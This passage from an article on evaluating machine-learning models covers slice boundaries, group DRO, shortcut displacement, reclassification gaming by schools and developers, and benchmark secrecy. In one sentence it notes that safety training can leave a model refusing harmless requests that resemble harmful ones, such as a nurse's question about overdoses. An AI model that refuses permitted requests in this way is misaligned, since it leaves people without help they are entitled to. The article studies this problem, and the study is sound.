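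Training and measurement used the same records, so the experiment doesn't test whether the fairness carries over to new communities. The auditor was a regression heuristic, so it could have missed some unfairness even though it found none.

### Groups that mix a shortcut with its exceptions

Group DRO also picks out the worst group, but only from a fixed list. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows that the method can fail when the listed groups are "imperfect partitions", meaning that they mix cases that follow a shortcut with cases that break it.

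Their example is abstract, but it can be restated using photographs of birds. Two batches contain the same number of photographs, and each has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds.

| | Over land | Over water |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | half landbirds, half waterbirds | all waterbirds |
| Batch 2 | all landbirds | half landbirds, half waterbirds |

The shortcut is to read the background and ignore the bird. The landbirds over water in batch 2 would teach a model not to do this, so a developer would like to give them more weight, but group DRO can only raise the weight of the whole batch, including all the landbirds over land, which teach the shortcut. Raising the weight of batch 1 also raises the weight of its waterbirds over water, which teach the same shortcut. No mixture of the two batches makes the background uninformative.

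An evaluator who reports scores by batch will miss the same failure. A model that uses only the background scores 75% in each batch and in any mixture of them, even though it gets every exception wrong.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), weights individual cases as well as groups. Within each group, it raises the weight of the training cases with the highest losses. It does this for a smaller fraction of the cases in larger groups. Cases that break the shortcut tend to have high losses, so GC-DRO raises their weight without raising the whole group's.

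The researchers tested this on three tasks. The first was recognising hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the shortcut. They grouped all 1,387 blond men with 48,749 dark-haired women. The second was judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, where negation words are a shortcut to "contradicts". The third was classifying tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, where dialect is a shortcut. The table shows accuracy on the correctly separated group where the model did worst, regardless of which groups were used in training.

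| Task | Standard training | Group DRO, separated groups | Group DRO, mixed groups | GC-DRO, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

With mixed groups, group DRO is hardly better than standard training, though a second version of it did 1 to 3 points better. GC-DRO recovers most of the lost performance, but average accuracy drops from 95.8% to 89.3% on hair colour and from 79.6% to 72.0% on tweets. The tweet result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points.

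The researchers designed the mixed groups in the first two tasks to cause problems. The tweet task is more worrying because its mixed groups were simply the four dialects, the taxonomy that many evaluators would choose first. Separating the groups properly meant using a separate group for each combination of dialect and tweet label.

GC-DRO still requires someone to know the correct group boundaries, at least for the validation data. Zhou and colleagues chose their settings and final models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with correctly separated groups.

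Even a correctly separated slice can contain two different populations. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) left blond men with glasses out of the CelebA training data, then tested on blond men with glasses. Worst-group accuracy under group DRO fell from 89.3% on the ordinary split to 59.8% on this one. Their own method, which is also designed to handle changes within a group, reached 72.1%.

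Some such changes matter less. When they put only waterfowl in the training slice for waterbirds over land and only seabirds in the test slice, group DRO scored 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on the ordinary data with its mislabelled species corrected.

### Moving cases instead of fixing them

A developer can also raise its score on a slice by changing which cases count towards it, as schools have done with pupils. In the 1996–97 school year, Florida introduced a test for judging its schools but did not count the scores of pupils in most disability categories. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, used records from six large counties to follow pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade over eight years.

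Among pupils poor enough to qualify for free school lunches, the share in exempt categories rose from 8.7% in 1991–92 to 10.6% in 1995–96, the last year before the test, and then to 13.2% by 1998–99. Among other pupils, it was 6.1%, 6.2% and 7.4% in the same years. Because the rise among poorer pupils began before the test, these overall shares alone are weak evidence that the test caused the later increase.

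The grade at which pupils were reclassified is better evidence. Fourth grade was the first in which the test had consequences for the school. After the test was introduced, the share of poorer third-graders who moved into an exempt category for fourth grade rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. The share did not change significantly at the other elementary grades the study compared, or among better-off pupils at any of them.

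The estimated size of the effect depends on how the analysis treats the earlier trend. If it ignores the trend, the test is estimated to have raised the chance of an exempt classification by 5.6 percentage points across all pupils. If it allows separate trends for poorer and better-off pupils, the estimates are 4.8 points for the poorer pupils and 0.9 for the rest. In the two counties that also had earlier test scores, the estimates are 2.8 and 1.2 points respectively. Pupils with low mathematics scores in the previous year were also more likely to move into an exempt category, and schools with many poor pupils moved more of them.

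Some of these pupils may have needed special education and been overlooked before, but that can't easily explain why the change was concentrated at the earliest grade that counted. Figlio and Getzler also cite Cullen and Reback, who found that schools in Texas, where a school's rewards jump at fixed thresholds, shaped the pool of tested pupils too.

*Accountability Texas-style* (2012) reports that Texas elementary schools disproportionately excluded low achievers from the state test, through special education, language exemptions and missing scores. The gains on that test did not appear on a low-stakes test. Part of this mismatch came from a change in who took the state test, but an evaluator who saw only the mismatch might conclude that teachers had taught to the test.

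The pupils can also be worse off. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* describes higher-performing Texas schools that sought favourable recognition mainly by exempting low scorers. Those pupils were later less likely to have completed college, and they earned less. But at schools at risk of missing the minimum standard, accountability led to long-term gains for pupils. Pressure on a slice can therefore lead to real improvement at one threshold but only reclassification at another.

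Counting the exempt category separately does not end the problem. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required states to count pupils with disabilities as a separate group and hold them to the same standard as other pupils. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would then have a reason to add "ringers" to that group, such as relatively strong pupils with mild dyslexia.

In AI evaluations, cases cross a boundary when somebody replaces the language detector, discards questions as ambiguous or stops counting the questions that a model refuses to answer. In a constructed example, a Swahili slice has 400 questions, and 100 of them mix Swahili with English. The model gets 90% of the unmixed questions right and 30% of the mixed ones, so the slice scores 75% and fails. A slice for "other languages" has 200 questions and scores 20%. A new detector then moves 60 mixed questions,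 18 of which the model gets right, from Swahili to "other languages". Swahili now scores 83% and passes, and "other languages" rises to 22%, although none of the model's answers have changed.

To separate repair from reclassification, an evaluator can score the new model under the old boundary. If $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the accuracies of the two models, and $S_{\text{old}}$ and $S_{\text{new}}$ are the slice before and after the change of boundary, then

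$$A_{\text{new}}(S_{\text{new}}) - A_{\text{old}}(S_{\text{old}}) = \underbrace{A_{\text{new}}(S_{\text{old}}) - A_{\text{old}}(S_{\text{old}})}_{\text{repair}} + \underbrace{A_{\text{new}}(S_{\text{new}}) - A_{\text{new}}(S_{\text{old}})}_{\text{reclassification}}.$$

In the example, reclassification contributes 8 points and repair contributes none. The calculation needs the old slice label of every case, including cases since discarded.

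### Choosing the boundaries after seeing the results

Fairness hacking means choosing, after seeing the results, the groups or measures that make a model look fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, discuss a related practice, "fairwashing", in which a developer builds a substitute model that looks fair to an auditor who relies on explanations of its decisions. Fairness hacking by choosing groups takes less work, because the developer only has to change the group boundaries.

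Suppose a model's users fall into six age bands of equal size, one for each decade from the twenties to the sixties and one for people aged 70 or over. The error rate is 40% in the oldest band and 10% in each of the others. The evaluation reports two slices, "younger" and "older", and each must have an error rate of at most 20%.

| "Older" starts at | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
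| Error rate of the older slice | 16% | 17.5% | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Result | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The failure doesn't show up at three of the five cut points. A developer could try all five and report the split at 50 without publishing anything false. Another who picked 50 in advance because it is a round number would publish the same table, so readers can't tell from the report alone which developer chose the split for its result. There is little direct evidence of how often developers do this, but an evaluator can easily rule it out by fixing the cut points before the test or asking for the score at every plausible one.

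### How crossing attributes uses up the data

Reporting every combination of attributes guards against the two-by-two problem, but each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of cells. The table assumes 4,000 questions spread evenly over the cells and a true error rate of 20%.

| Attributes crossed | Cells | Questions per cell | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
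| 4 | 16 | 250 | ±5 points |
| 6 | 64 | about 62 | ±10 points |
| 8 | 256 | about 16 | ±20 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 4 | Too few to say |

With ten attributes, keeping 62 questions in each cell would take more than 63,000 questions. Real attributes don't split questions evenly, so some cells run out of questions much sooner. An evaluator who looks for the worst cell will also find one that looks bad by chance. If 64 cells all have a true error rate of 20%, the highest measured rate will usually be above 30%.

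Crossing attributes in pairs needs far fewer questions. Ten attributes make 45 pairs and 180 cells, and each cell has about 1,000 of the 4,000 questions. But checking pairs can still miss a failure, just as checking single attributes did. If the error rate is 40% when an odd number of three particular attributes are present and 0% otherwise, every cell of every pair has an error rate of 20%.

Kearns and colleagues note that the data needed to estimate all $2^d$ groups grow only in proportion to the number of attributes $d$. This holds for their measure, which weights groups by size, so a tiny group can contribute very little. An evaluator who wants the actual error rate for every group still needs enough questions in each one.

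### A checklist for slice boundaries

1. Cross the attributes. Start with all pairs, and add a three-way combination where there is a reason to suspect one, such as dialect, topic and the type of answer. Cross the attributes with the correct label as well, since the tweet experiment failed without it. At the usual 5% significance level, 180 cells will produce about nine false alarms, so retest any suspicious cell on fresh questions. Algorithms that search for slices can take over when there are too many combinations to list.

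2. Vary the cut points. For each slice based on a number, such as age, length or date, move the boundary up and down and plot the score. If a small move turns a pass into a fail, report the finer bands. Do the same with the confidence threshold of any classifier that assigns cases to slices.

3. Compare the spread of errors within slices. Divide each slice by something that did not define it, such as the source, author or template of the questions, and ask whether the error rates differ by more than chance. In the two-by-two case, the Swahili slice splits by topic into 0% and 40%, with 100 questions each, which is far outside chance. Without any such labels, run each question ten times. A 20% error rate might mean that every question fails twice, or that a fifth of the questions fail every time. The second pattern suggests a distinct kind of case inside the slice, and the evaluator should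 read those questions.

4. Track how many cases each slice holds. Record the counts every round, together with the cases that are unclassified, exempt or discarded, and list which cases changed slice and who changed them. If each round draws 10,000 new questions from the same source and 4% of that source is in Swahili, the slice should have about 400 questions, give or take 40. A fall to 340 needs an explanation before anyone reads the score.

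## Tracing failures that move into untracked categories

Fixing a model's failures on one slice can cause failures elsewhere, even when the slice is sensibly defined and its higher score reflects a real improvement. This is particularly likely when the model relies on several shortcuts at once.

Suppose an image classifier tells landbirds from waterbirds partly by the bird, partly by the background, and partly by a watermark that appears on most waterbird photographs. When a landbird photograph has the watermark, the land behind the bird still pushes the model towards the right answer. If the developer trains the model to ignore backgrounds, the watermark outweighs the bird itself, and the model misclassifies the bird as a waterbird. The score on unusual backgrounds goes up, but the model gets worse at landbirds with watermarks, a category that nobody tracks.

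The usual tests would miss failures that move into untracked categories. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that these tests mainly confirm that a model avoids specific known shortcuts, and that removing those shortcuts can lead the model to exploit others.

### Cars on the wrong background

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) named the effect and gave the first controlled demonstration of it. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to the car's right. The model has to classify the car as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the car type (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck). The object, chosen independently, also matches in 95% of them (a fire hydrant for a sedan, a cow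 for a truck).

Of the 8,000 training images, about 7,220 therefore have two matching cues, 380 have only the background reversed, 380 have only the object reversed, and 20 have both reversed. The four combinations are equally common in the test set.

For each kind of reversal, Li and colleagues report a gap, the drop in accuracy from the training mixture. They did not rely on worst-group accuracy because it mostly reflects images with both cues reversed, which makes it little use for measuring each shortcut separately.

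The table shows accuracies for group DRO, the worst-group training method, converted back from the researchers' gaps. The columns differ in which shortcuts the researchers labelled for the method.

| Test images | Standard training | Background labels only | Object labels only | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 99% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Background reversed | 82% | 92% | 64% | 81% |
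| Object reversed | 86% | 69% | 95% | 88% |
| Both reversed | 28% | 40% | 41% | 75% |
| Average of the four | 74% | 75% | 74% | 84% |

With background labels alone, accuracy rises by 10 points on images where the background is reversed and falls by 17 points on those where the object is reversed. Object labels alone have the opposite effect. In both cases the average over the four combinations barely changes, so the method has mostly moved failures from some images to others. With both labels, the average rises by 10 points, though accuracy falls somewhat on images where both cues match.

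Three other methods that use shortcut labels showed the same pattern. With labels for only one shortcut, all four methods widened the gap for the other, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. The largest increase came from discarding images until the labelled groups were equal in size. With object labels, this widened the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points.

None of the four methods widened either gap when given both labels, but a gap can narrow because accuracy fell. When the method that discards images used both labels, it cut the background gap to 4.7 points, mainly because accuracy on the training mixture fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. Accuracy on images with a reversed background also fell, from 82% to 66%. Evaluators should ask for the accuracies used to calculate any gap.

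Methods that use no shortcut labels can also displace failures. CutMix, a general-purpose method that pastes patches of one training image into another, tripled the background gap to 45.0 points. EIIL estimates the groups from the behaviour of a briefly trained model. After one pass through the data, that model's predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When EIIL used the one-pass model, the background gap was 4.2 points and the object gap 24.7. With the two-pass model, the gaps were 21.5 and 6.8 points. The extra pass changed which gap widened, and a developer without labels for both shortcuts could not have seen the change.

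Some methods caused no displacement here. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, narrowed both gaps slightly, as did DebiAN, another method that guesses the groups. Li and colleagues' method, which trains a separate final layer for each known shortcut, brought both single-shortcut gaps below 3 points. Several of the reported increases are also small, such as the rise in one background gap from 15.3 to 15.8 points.

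The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many "carton" photographs in ImageNet's training set carry a Chinese watermark, a shortcut that earlier benchmarks had not covered. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a standard model's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training against texture or background shortcuts appeared to increase reliance on the watermark, which then raised accuracy on real cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 without that training. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three photographs.

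### A rule for which slice breaks

Li and colleagues left a theory of the effect to future work. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) provides one for a simplified linear model. This theory goes further than the group DRO result described earlier, which proves that some omitted group may suffer but doesn't identify which one.

In Alavi's model, an input contains a core feature, which ought to decide the answer, and some number of shortcuts. Each has a salience, which measures how strongly it pushes the model's answer. In the version based on logistic regression, a cue that points to the right answer with probability $\rho$ in training has a salience of

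$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

A cue has a salience of about 2.9 if it is right 95% of the time and zero if it is right half of the time.

A developer covers a shortcut by randomising its cue in the training data, for instance by giving every bird a randomly chosen background. The cue is then correct half the time, so its salience drops to zero. Shortcuts the developer hasn't treated this way are uncovered.

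The test slices are defined by which shortcuts are reversed, meaning that they point to the wrong answer. If the cues are independent of one another for any given label, their log-odds add up. When $U$ is the set of uncovered shortcuts and $F$ the set of reversed ones, the margin on a slice is

$$M(F) = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{j \in U,\; j \notin F} s_j \;-\; \sum_{j \in U,\; j \in F} s_j.$$

If the core feature points the right way in the test cases, the model is right on that slice when the margin is above zero and wrong otherwise. Covered shortcuts drop out of the sum. Alavi proves that the same rule holds for a second version, in which the model fits noiseless training data perfectly and salience is the squared size of the feature.

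In a constructed case, the core has a salience of 1, the background 4 and the watermark 2.

| Slice | Before | After covering the background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reversed | 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Background reversed | 1 − 4 + 2 = −1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Watermark reversed | 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Both reversed | 1 − 4 − 2 = −5 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

Covering the background fixes the slice where the background was reversed but breaks the slice where the watermark is reversed. The old model got the second slice right only because the background pointed to the correct answer there. In general, covering a shortcut breaks a slice if the shortcut pointed to the correct answer there and the slice's old margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's salience. In the second slice, the old margin was 3 and the background's salience was 4.

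Li and colleagues describe a different effect, in which mitigating one shortcut amplifies *reliance* on others. In the constructed case, the watermark's salience stays at 2, and only the background's offsetting influence is gone. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model relies more on another shortcut. To test that, an evaluator would have to change the watermark and measure how much the model's output changes.

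The order of repairs also matters. If the developer covers the watermark first, the margins for the last three slices become −3, 5 and −3, and no slice changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Covering both shortcuts gives every slice a margin of 1, so all of them are right.

Covering more shortcuts always improves the lowest margin, which is the core's salience minus the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts. In the table, this margin rises from −5 to −1, but worst-group accuracy stays at zero because the model is still wrong when both cues are reversed. Worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't reflect the progress on that slice or the damage to the watermark slice.

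The guarantee also applies only to the worst of all the combinations, so a taxonomy that leaves some out can show a decline. If the core has a salience of 1 and each shortcut has 2, the slices with one reversed cue start with margins of 1, and both pass. After the developer covers the background, the watermark slice's margin falls to −1 and the slice fails. If the report has no slice for both cues reversed, its worst-group accuracy falls from 100% to zero, although the lowest margin across all combinations has improved from −3 to −1.

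A developer doesn't always need to cover every shortcut, because the model gets every slice right once the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts. For example, a watermark with a salience of 0.5 would be harmless once the developer had covered the background. Covering the most salient shortcuts first reaches that point with the fewest repairs.

Faulty edits make a partial repair riskier. An automatic editor that replaces backgrounds may sometimes also change the bird, while the old label stays attached, and this weakens the core. For a core that is right with probability $p$ and a single uncovered shortcut that is right with probability $\rho$, the share of faulty edits must stay below

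$$\delta^{*} = \frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}.$$

If the core is right 95% of the time and the watermark 90%, the limit is 5.6%. When the developer covers the watermark too, $\rho$ becomes 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%.

### Two shortcuts, then eight

Alavi tested the rule on a variant of Waterbirds with two shortcuts. Each image places a cut-out photograph of a bird on a photograph of land or water, and some images carry a semi-transparent stock-photo watermark. In training, the background matches the bird in 95% of images and the watermark does in 90%.

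Over five training runs, the standard model averaged 91.9% accuracy when only the background was reversed, 97.3% when only the watermark was, and 66.5% when both were. Covering the background raised accuracy to 93.4% when both were reversed, but lowered it to 93.5% when only the watermark was, more than doubling the error rate there. Covering the watermark instead raised accuracy to 85.8% when both were reversed and lowered it to 86.2% when only the background was. With both covered, accuracy was above 98% in all three cases. Each single repair made one case worse, but the loss was much smaller than the gain, and a developer who could make only one repair should accept it.

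In these runs, when the repair covered only the background, worst-group accuracy also fell from 93.4% to 63.4% if 5% of the edits mistakenly swapped in the wrong kind of bird.

Displacement can also be far larger than the gains. In another test, Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts, such as coloured patches, tints and stripes, to small photographs of cats and dogs. Each shortcut matched the animal 95% of the time. He then covered four of them. The table gives average accuracies over five runs.

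| Test images | Standard training | Four covered | All eight covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mixture | 99.9% | 99.2% | 72.6% |
| Only covered-four shortcuts reversed | 98.0% | 100.0% | 71.7% |
| Only the other four reversed | 89.7% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| Worst of all 256 combinations | 0% | 0% | 68.6% |

(The second and third rows average over the 15 ways of reversing one or more of the four.)

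A developer who tracked only the four covered shortcuts would report 100% accuracy on them and 99.2% on ordinary images, but accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only shortcuts from the other four were reversed. These images formed 15 slices, one for each combination of reversed shortcuts. Eleven slices got significantly worse and none improved. The remaining four each had a single shortcut reversed, so the other three uncovered shortcuts could still outweigh it. Worst-group accuracy over all 256 combinations of the eight shortcuts was zero before and after.

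The last column also shows that covering all eight shortcuts lowered accuracy by 17.1 points where only the second four were reversed. In this setup, a model can reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone, and it had been using the shortcuts to get right answers it could not otherwise get. Some loss of accuracy outside the tracked slices may therefore be unavoidable when shortcuts are removed.

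In a related experiment with four shortcuts, Alavi covered every combination of them. Of the statistically significant changes in slice accuracy, 97.6% went in the direction the theory predicts. One prediction failed. Covering another shortcut should not have affected slices whose reversed shortcuts were all covered already, but it lowered their accuracy by 8.5 points on average. Alavi attributes the drop to images on which the core feature itself misleads the model, a case the basic rule leaves out.

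Alavi also repeated part of the UrbanCars comparison over three runs. JTT, a method that gives extra weight to images an early model got wrong, narrowed the background gap from 8.3 to 1.2 points but widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4. Four methods, including two versions of Alavi's own, kept every gap within 5 points. EIIL left the object gap at 10.1, though it had more than doubled that gap in Li and colleagues' experiments. How much a method shifts failures from one category to another evidently depends on training details as well as the method.

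There are reasons for caution about both the theory and the size of these effects. The theory describes a linear model with independent cues, trained on data in which every input has been edited. When Alavi edited only half of the inputs in a simulation, 35% of the predicted losses occurred. He also chose the strength of the added shortcuts so that standard models would use them, so the 42.4 points aren't an estimate for real data. *MiMu* (2025), a paper on a method for reducing shortcut use in transformers, speculates that a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one, which a simple sum of fixed saliences would not allow.

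The paper is also recent and has one author, who discloses that AI tools helped to formulate the theory, draft the proofs, and design and run the experiments. He reports that he reviewed the work and that a separate model-based review checked the proofs, but independent replication would matter more than either review.

### Penalties and unknown concepts

Instead of editing data, a developer can use regularisation, which adds a penalty that discourages the model from relying heavily on suspect features. This can fail because real features are often correlated, a fact the additive theory leaves out.

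*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses when such penalties work. Its theory covers L1 penalties, which push some weights to exactly zero, and a variant called EYE, which uses expert knowledge of which features are relevant. Both can strengthen a shortcut that is correlated with a concept that matters to the answer but that the developer hasn't identified.

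For example, suppose disease severity affects the outcome but nobody recorded it, and the sickest patients were mostly X-rayed on a portable scanner. Scanner type then predicts severity. If a penalty suppresses the other features that predict severity, the model may rely more on scanner type. It will then fail on mild cases from the portable scanner, a slice that a taxonomy based on recorded diagnoses would not include.

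L2 penalties, which shrink all weights more evenly, do reduce the shortcut, but Hong and colleagues show that they can also shrink causal features. In Alavi's terms, that would lower the core's salience and reduce the margin on every slice.

### The evidence from language models

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, lists how coexisting shortcuts affect each other as an open research question. Alavi's text experiment offers a modest example of displacement. He trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. He then tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that catch models which assume one sentence follows from another because their wording overlaps.

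One of his baseline methods selects from 12 kinds of rewriting, such as changing names or adding a negation, and trains the model to give the same answer before and after. The first kind it selected was lengthening the second sentence. After training on that alone, accuracy on HANS fell from 59.0% to 56.6%, but it had risen to 62.3% by the time six kinds of rewriting had been added.

Alavi describes the initial fall as a Whac-a-Mole step, but it is only 2.4 points, and results from standard training varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2. Longer training may explain part of the recovery, along with the added rewrites. Training on all 12 kinds from the start gave 59.4% after 4,000 steps and 63.3% after 12,000.

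In the language-model experiments described earlier, failures also became less common in whole categories left out of training, which is the opposite of displacement. Alavi's rule may explain this. If training strengthens the core, for example by teaching a model to recognise and refuse harmful requests in general, the margin rises on every slice. Training leaves some slices without support when it removes a cue without adding any competence. This explanation is inferred from a model of image shortcuts, and nobody has shown that refusals follow the same rule.

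Those experiments mostly tested for other harms. A model that refuses more may also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, and a taxonomy that contains only hazards has no category for those refusals.

### Comparing the old and new models

When an auditor finds a weak slice in a new model, the repair may have caused the weakness, or the old model may already have had it. The auditor needs to run the old model on the same cases to find out, because the new model's score alone can't show whether the weakness is new.

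In this constructed example, three companies have fixed their models' failures in Swahili. Each company's new model scores 55% on the same 400 Yoruba questions, which no earlier evaluation tracked. The changes are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals from the paired formula used earlier for gains.

| Company | Old model | New model | Change | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 70% | 55% | −15 (−20 to −10) | New failure |
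| F | 56% | 55% | −1 (−5 to 3) | Old failure, newly noticed |
| G | 40% | 55% | +15 (10 to 20) | Old failure, partly repaired |

At Company E, the new model correctly answers 30 questions that the old model got wrong, but misses 90 that the old model got right. At Company F, the figures are 40 and 44. At each company, the old and new models must be tested with the same prompts, settings and scoring rule. Otherwise, a stricter scoring rule alone could produce Company E's result.

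A new failure counts as displacement only if the repair caused it. Company E may also have switched to a cheaper base model in the same six months. The company can check by training a control model with every change except the Swahili work. If the control scores 68% on Yoruba, the Swahili work accounts for 13 of the 15 lost points. If it scores 56%, the Swahili work accounts for about one, and the company should look elsewhere for the cause. Retraining can move slice scores by chance, so it is better to train each version several times. If a control would cost too much, the auditor can report that performance fell after the repair without claiming that the repair caused it.

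Alavi's rule also helps auditors choose which untracked slices to test. The most vulnerable slices are those where the old model did well with help from the cue that the developer has since removed. An auditor can find them by keeping that cue pointed at the right answer and reversing another cue. After a background repair on Waterbirds, for example, the auditor would test landbirds over land with a watermark. Testing only unusual backgrounds would keep showing improvements and miss these failures.

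Reversing several cues together is worthwhile because, in the eight-shortcut test, every slice with a single uncovered cue reversed looked safe, and the losses appeared when two or more were reversed. Changing one cue at a time also understated how much the standard model used each cue. Randomising any one of the eight changed at most 1.3% of its answers, and a search that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A search that measured changes in the model's confidence found all eight in every run. For a language model, the equivalent measure of confidence is the difference in log-probability between the right answer and the most probable wrong one. If the developer doesn't release probabilities, asking each question many times gives a rougher measure.

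As with the earlier tests, the auditor should choose the slices before seeing the new model's results and confirm any drop on fresh cases. A finding of no drop applies only to the slices tested, and with 400 questions per slice, the comparison could easily miss a loss of 3 or 4 points.

A repair can still be worthwhile even when displacement is confirmed. To check, an evaluator can multiply each slice's change in accuracy by its share of real use and add up the results. If Swahili makes up 4% of the questions that Company E's users ask, a 35-point gain there adds 1.4 points to overall accuracy. If Yoruba makes up 2%, the 15-point loss there subtracts only 0.3 points. If Yoruba makes up 10%, the loss is 1.5 points, and the repair leaves users slightly worse off on average.

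## Deciding what to disclose: items, categories or weights

The tests for narrow gains and displaced failures work only if the evaluator has some slices that the developer did not prepare for. To get them, the evaluator has to keep the test items, the slice definitions or the weights secret. Evidence for hiding one of these is often weak evidence for hiding another.

Jeremy Bentham made the basic argument for secrecy in 1830, when he wrote that civil service candidates would have to study a whole subject if they could not know which part the examiners would choose. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how law schools gamed the U.S. News ranking, which had published weights of 40% for reputation, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' jobs and 15% for resources. Some schools cut full-time places to raise their students' median test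 score, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

### Hiding the test items

Few evaluators dispute the case for hiding items. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a test of GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the older answers.

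In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should treat a test as leaked once anyone has put its data online or sent it to a model. If a test can't be both reproducible and secure against leaks, they would give up reproducibility. They did this work at Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but they also have long experience of leaks. In a contest to predict earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data. In another, to detect alien radio signals, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels, so the timestamps revealed the labels.

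If an evaluator tests a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can log every question and work out the hidden slice definitions from them. The definitions may therefore stay secret from that developer only until the first test.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, discloses its categories but hides most of its items. Its safety benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), launched with 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, 1,000 per hazard category in each set. MLCommons published a tenth of the practice prompts and offered the rest on request. It also held prompts in reserve to rotate into the official set and check for overfitting.

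The practice and official prompts are drawn at random from the same pool, so the practice prompts give developers a representative sample of the test. For the same reason, the official prompts would expose a developer that fitted the items, as Company A did in the earlier comparison, but not one that fitted the slice, as Company B did.

### Two slices and one unit of effort

A constructed model shows what hiding the categories or weights can add. A company divides one unit of effort between two slices, and its score on each is the square root of the effort it puts there. If the company knows that only slice 1 counts, it puts all its effort there, scoring 1 on slice 1 and 0 on slice 2. If it knows only that each slice is equally likely to be the one that counts, it splits its effort evenly and scores 0.71 on both.

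More generally, suppose the company believes that slice 1 will count with probability $p$, and otherwise slice 2 will. If it spends $x$ on slice 1, its expected score and best choice are

$$p\sqrt{x} + (1-p)\sqrt{1-x}, \qquad x^{*} = \frac{p^{2}}{p^{2}+(1-p)^{2}}.$$

| Company's belief that slice 1 will count | Effort on slice 2 | Score on slice 1 | Score on slice 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
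| 90% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 16% | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A secret that the company can guess with 90% confidence is worth very little.

The company would also split its effort equally if the evaluator published both slices and averaged their scores. So in this model, an evaluator who can test both slices gains nothing from secrecy. Secrecy helps when there are more slices than the evaluator can test.

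The equal split depends on diminishing returns. If each score equals the effort put into it, the expected score under a coin toss is $\frac{1}{2}x + \frac{1}{2}(1-x) = \frac{1}{2}$ for any split. A risk-neutral company, which cares only about its average result, then has no reason to balance its work. If slice 2 takes even slightly more effort to improve, the company will put all its effort into slice 1, and the benefit of secrecy disappears. A company that dislikes risk may still split its effort to avoid the chance of scoring zero.

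A high pass mark can also undo the benefit of hiding which slice will count. With square-root scores and a pass mark of 0.6, the company needs 0.36 units of effort per slice and can pass on both. With a pass mark of 0.8, it needs 0.64 units per slice and can pass on only one. Splitting its effort equally would guarantee a fail, so the company does better to put all its effort into one slice and pass half of the time. An evaluator who hides which slice will count should set a mark that a company can reach on all of them.

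### Hiding the weights

Ederer and colleagues analyse secret weights in a model of an employer and a worker. The worker has two tasks, and the employer sees a noisy measure of his effort on each. One task is $\lambda$ times as hard for him as the other, and only he knows which. The employer wants him to do both. Her benefit is a weighted average of his efforts, in which the task he puts less effort into counts $\delta$ times as much as the other.

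Suppose the employer publishes a linear pay formula, with a fixed rate for each task. To get a worker to do the task he dislikes, she has to pay $\lambda$ times as much for it as for the other task. But a worker who prefers that task will take the same contract and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts can get both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

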